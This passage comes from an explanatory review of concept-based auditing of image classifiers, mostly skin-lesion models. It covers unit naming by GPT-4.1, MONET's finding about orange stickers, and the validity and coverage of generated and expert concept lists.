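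$$1 - \frac{L(\hat{a}) - L(a)}{L(0) - L(a)}$$

where $L$ is the classifier's loss, a measure of its errors, with the original activations $a$, the reconstructed ones $\hat{a}$, or zeros. If these losses are 0.5, 0.6 and 4.5, the units recover 1 − 0.1/4, or 97.5%, of what the activations contribute. This is a direct measure of coverage, and a list of words provides nothing like it.

The recovered share is an average, and the researchers discard rarely active units as long as it falls by no more than about 1%. A unit for band-aids could therefore be discarded if few images contain band-aids, even if the unit decided the diagnosis in those images.

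For each remaining unit, the language model GPT-4.1 receives ten images that strongly activate the unit and ten that don't, and generates a name. De Santis and colleagues write that the name "is only a hypothesis". They have GPT-4.1 label up to 1,000 images for the named concept and train a new layer on those labels to score the concept, rather than using the unit itself as the score.

This is more careful than trusting the name, but the check is not independent, because GPT-4.1 also receives the 25 images that most activate the unit while it labels. If a unit responds to rulers but is named "dark border", GPT-4.1 might label images by their resemblance to those 25 examples, and the wrong name would go unnoticed. A dermatologist who saw only the name and the new images would be a better judge.

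### MONET and the orange stickers

MONET, a version of CLIP for dermatology, labels images with concepts that people supply, scoring how well each image fits a term such as "ulcer". Its developers trained it on more than 100,000 skin images paired with text from medical articles and textbooks. According to the University of Washington's *MONET helps paint a clearer picture of medical AI systems* (2024), board-certified dermatologists verified its annotations, which were comparable to those of models trained on small hand-labelled datasets.

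MONET's developers used it to examine ISIC, the public archive of more than 70,000 dermoscopic images, and found that lesions with an orange sticker beside them were mostly benign. Chanwoo Kim, the lead author, suggests that doctors often used the stickers on children, whose lesions tend to be harmless. A classifier trained on the archive could learn that a sticker means "benign". The finding is about the data, so an auditor would still have to test whether a particular classifier has learned this association.

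SkinCon's 48 terms are medical, so they could not have revealed the stickers. With MONET, an auditor can add "orange sticker" by typing it, without asking anyone to label thousands of images. This lets an audit cover more concepts, but someone still has to think of each one.

### Generated lists and labels against human ones

In *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025) kept the human vocabulary and replaced only the human labeller with a model, so their study tests label validity. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, CLIP's labels averaged 58% precision and 65% recall against human labels. LLaVA, a small model that answers questions about images, did best, with 69% precision and 67% recall, though larger models might do better.

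On CUB, Grounding DINO, a detector that searches for objects described in words, reached 97% and 90%. These scores may overstate its performance. De Santis and colleagues point out that in the concept model built around this detector, the labels depend on the image's class. If Debole and colleagues used the detector in the same way, it may have searched mainly for attributes already listed for the bird's species, and nearly all of those would count as correct under CUB's species-level labels.

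Class predictions were again accurate even where concept scores were poor. On CelebA, a label-free model predicted the person's recorded gender with an F1 of 0.99, higher than the 0.95 of a model trained on human concept labels. Its concept scores agreed much less well with the human labels, at 0.41 against 0.75. Debole and colleagues call this measure AUROC, but some of their values are as low as 0.17, which would mean that the model tended to score a concept higher when it was absent. The ranking of the models is probably more reliable than the exact values.

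Two other studies compared the lists themselves. In *CLIP-Free, Label Free, Unsupervised Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), four networks were 2.3 to 2.9 points more accurate with a general list written in advance than with a generated one. The paper attributes this to false associations in generated lists, which is plausible, but accuracy alone cannot confirm it. *Concepts from Representations* (2026) reports higher accuracy with its own method of creating concepts than with a generated list, and a human evaluation confirmed that the method avoided non-visual concepts. Accuracy also rose with the number of concepts up to about 300, so comparisons between lists should account for their length.

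Clinicians did not rate a generated list alongside an expert one in any of these studies. Oikarinen and colleagues themselves recommend using existing concept labels for medical images that have them, and they suggest that generating lists might work best in collaboration with an expert.

### What a plausible list is evidence of

A concept list can look complete to a specialist and still omit a great deal. *DermKG* (2026) measured this for SkinCon's expert vocabulary of 48 concepts. The 3,230 labelled images have only 813 different combinations of these concepts, so a classifier that sees only the concept labels can't exceed 38.9% accuracy in naming the disease. Derm7pt's seven signs impose the same kind of limit.

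A language model can easily write a longer list, and asking it for things seen around an object is useful because RIVAL10's vocabulary had no words for the sea around a ship. But Oikarinen and colleagues left that prompt out for CUB, where the background could also matter. A list of what people usually mention is also unlikely to include a camera's colour cast. A list's plausibility is therefore weak evidence of coverage, and it is no evidence of label validity, because the list would look just as plausible if CLIP's scores were random.

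A language model's proposal of a concept is some evidence of property validity, since language models learn from text in which people describe what things look like. Flippers, for example, do suggest a scuba diver. But a photograph of a diver from the front may not show flippers, so a property that required them would have the same fault as RIVAL10's rules about cats' tails.

A worse example in the skin lists is "irregular shape", which was one of LAD's main concepts for harmless moles even though doctors treat an irregular shape as a warning sign of melanoma. A dermatologist could question that entry just by reading the list, but testing whether the "irregular shape" score responds to shape would require labelled images of regular and irregular moles.
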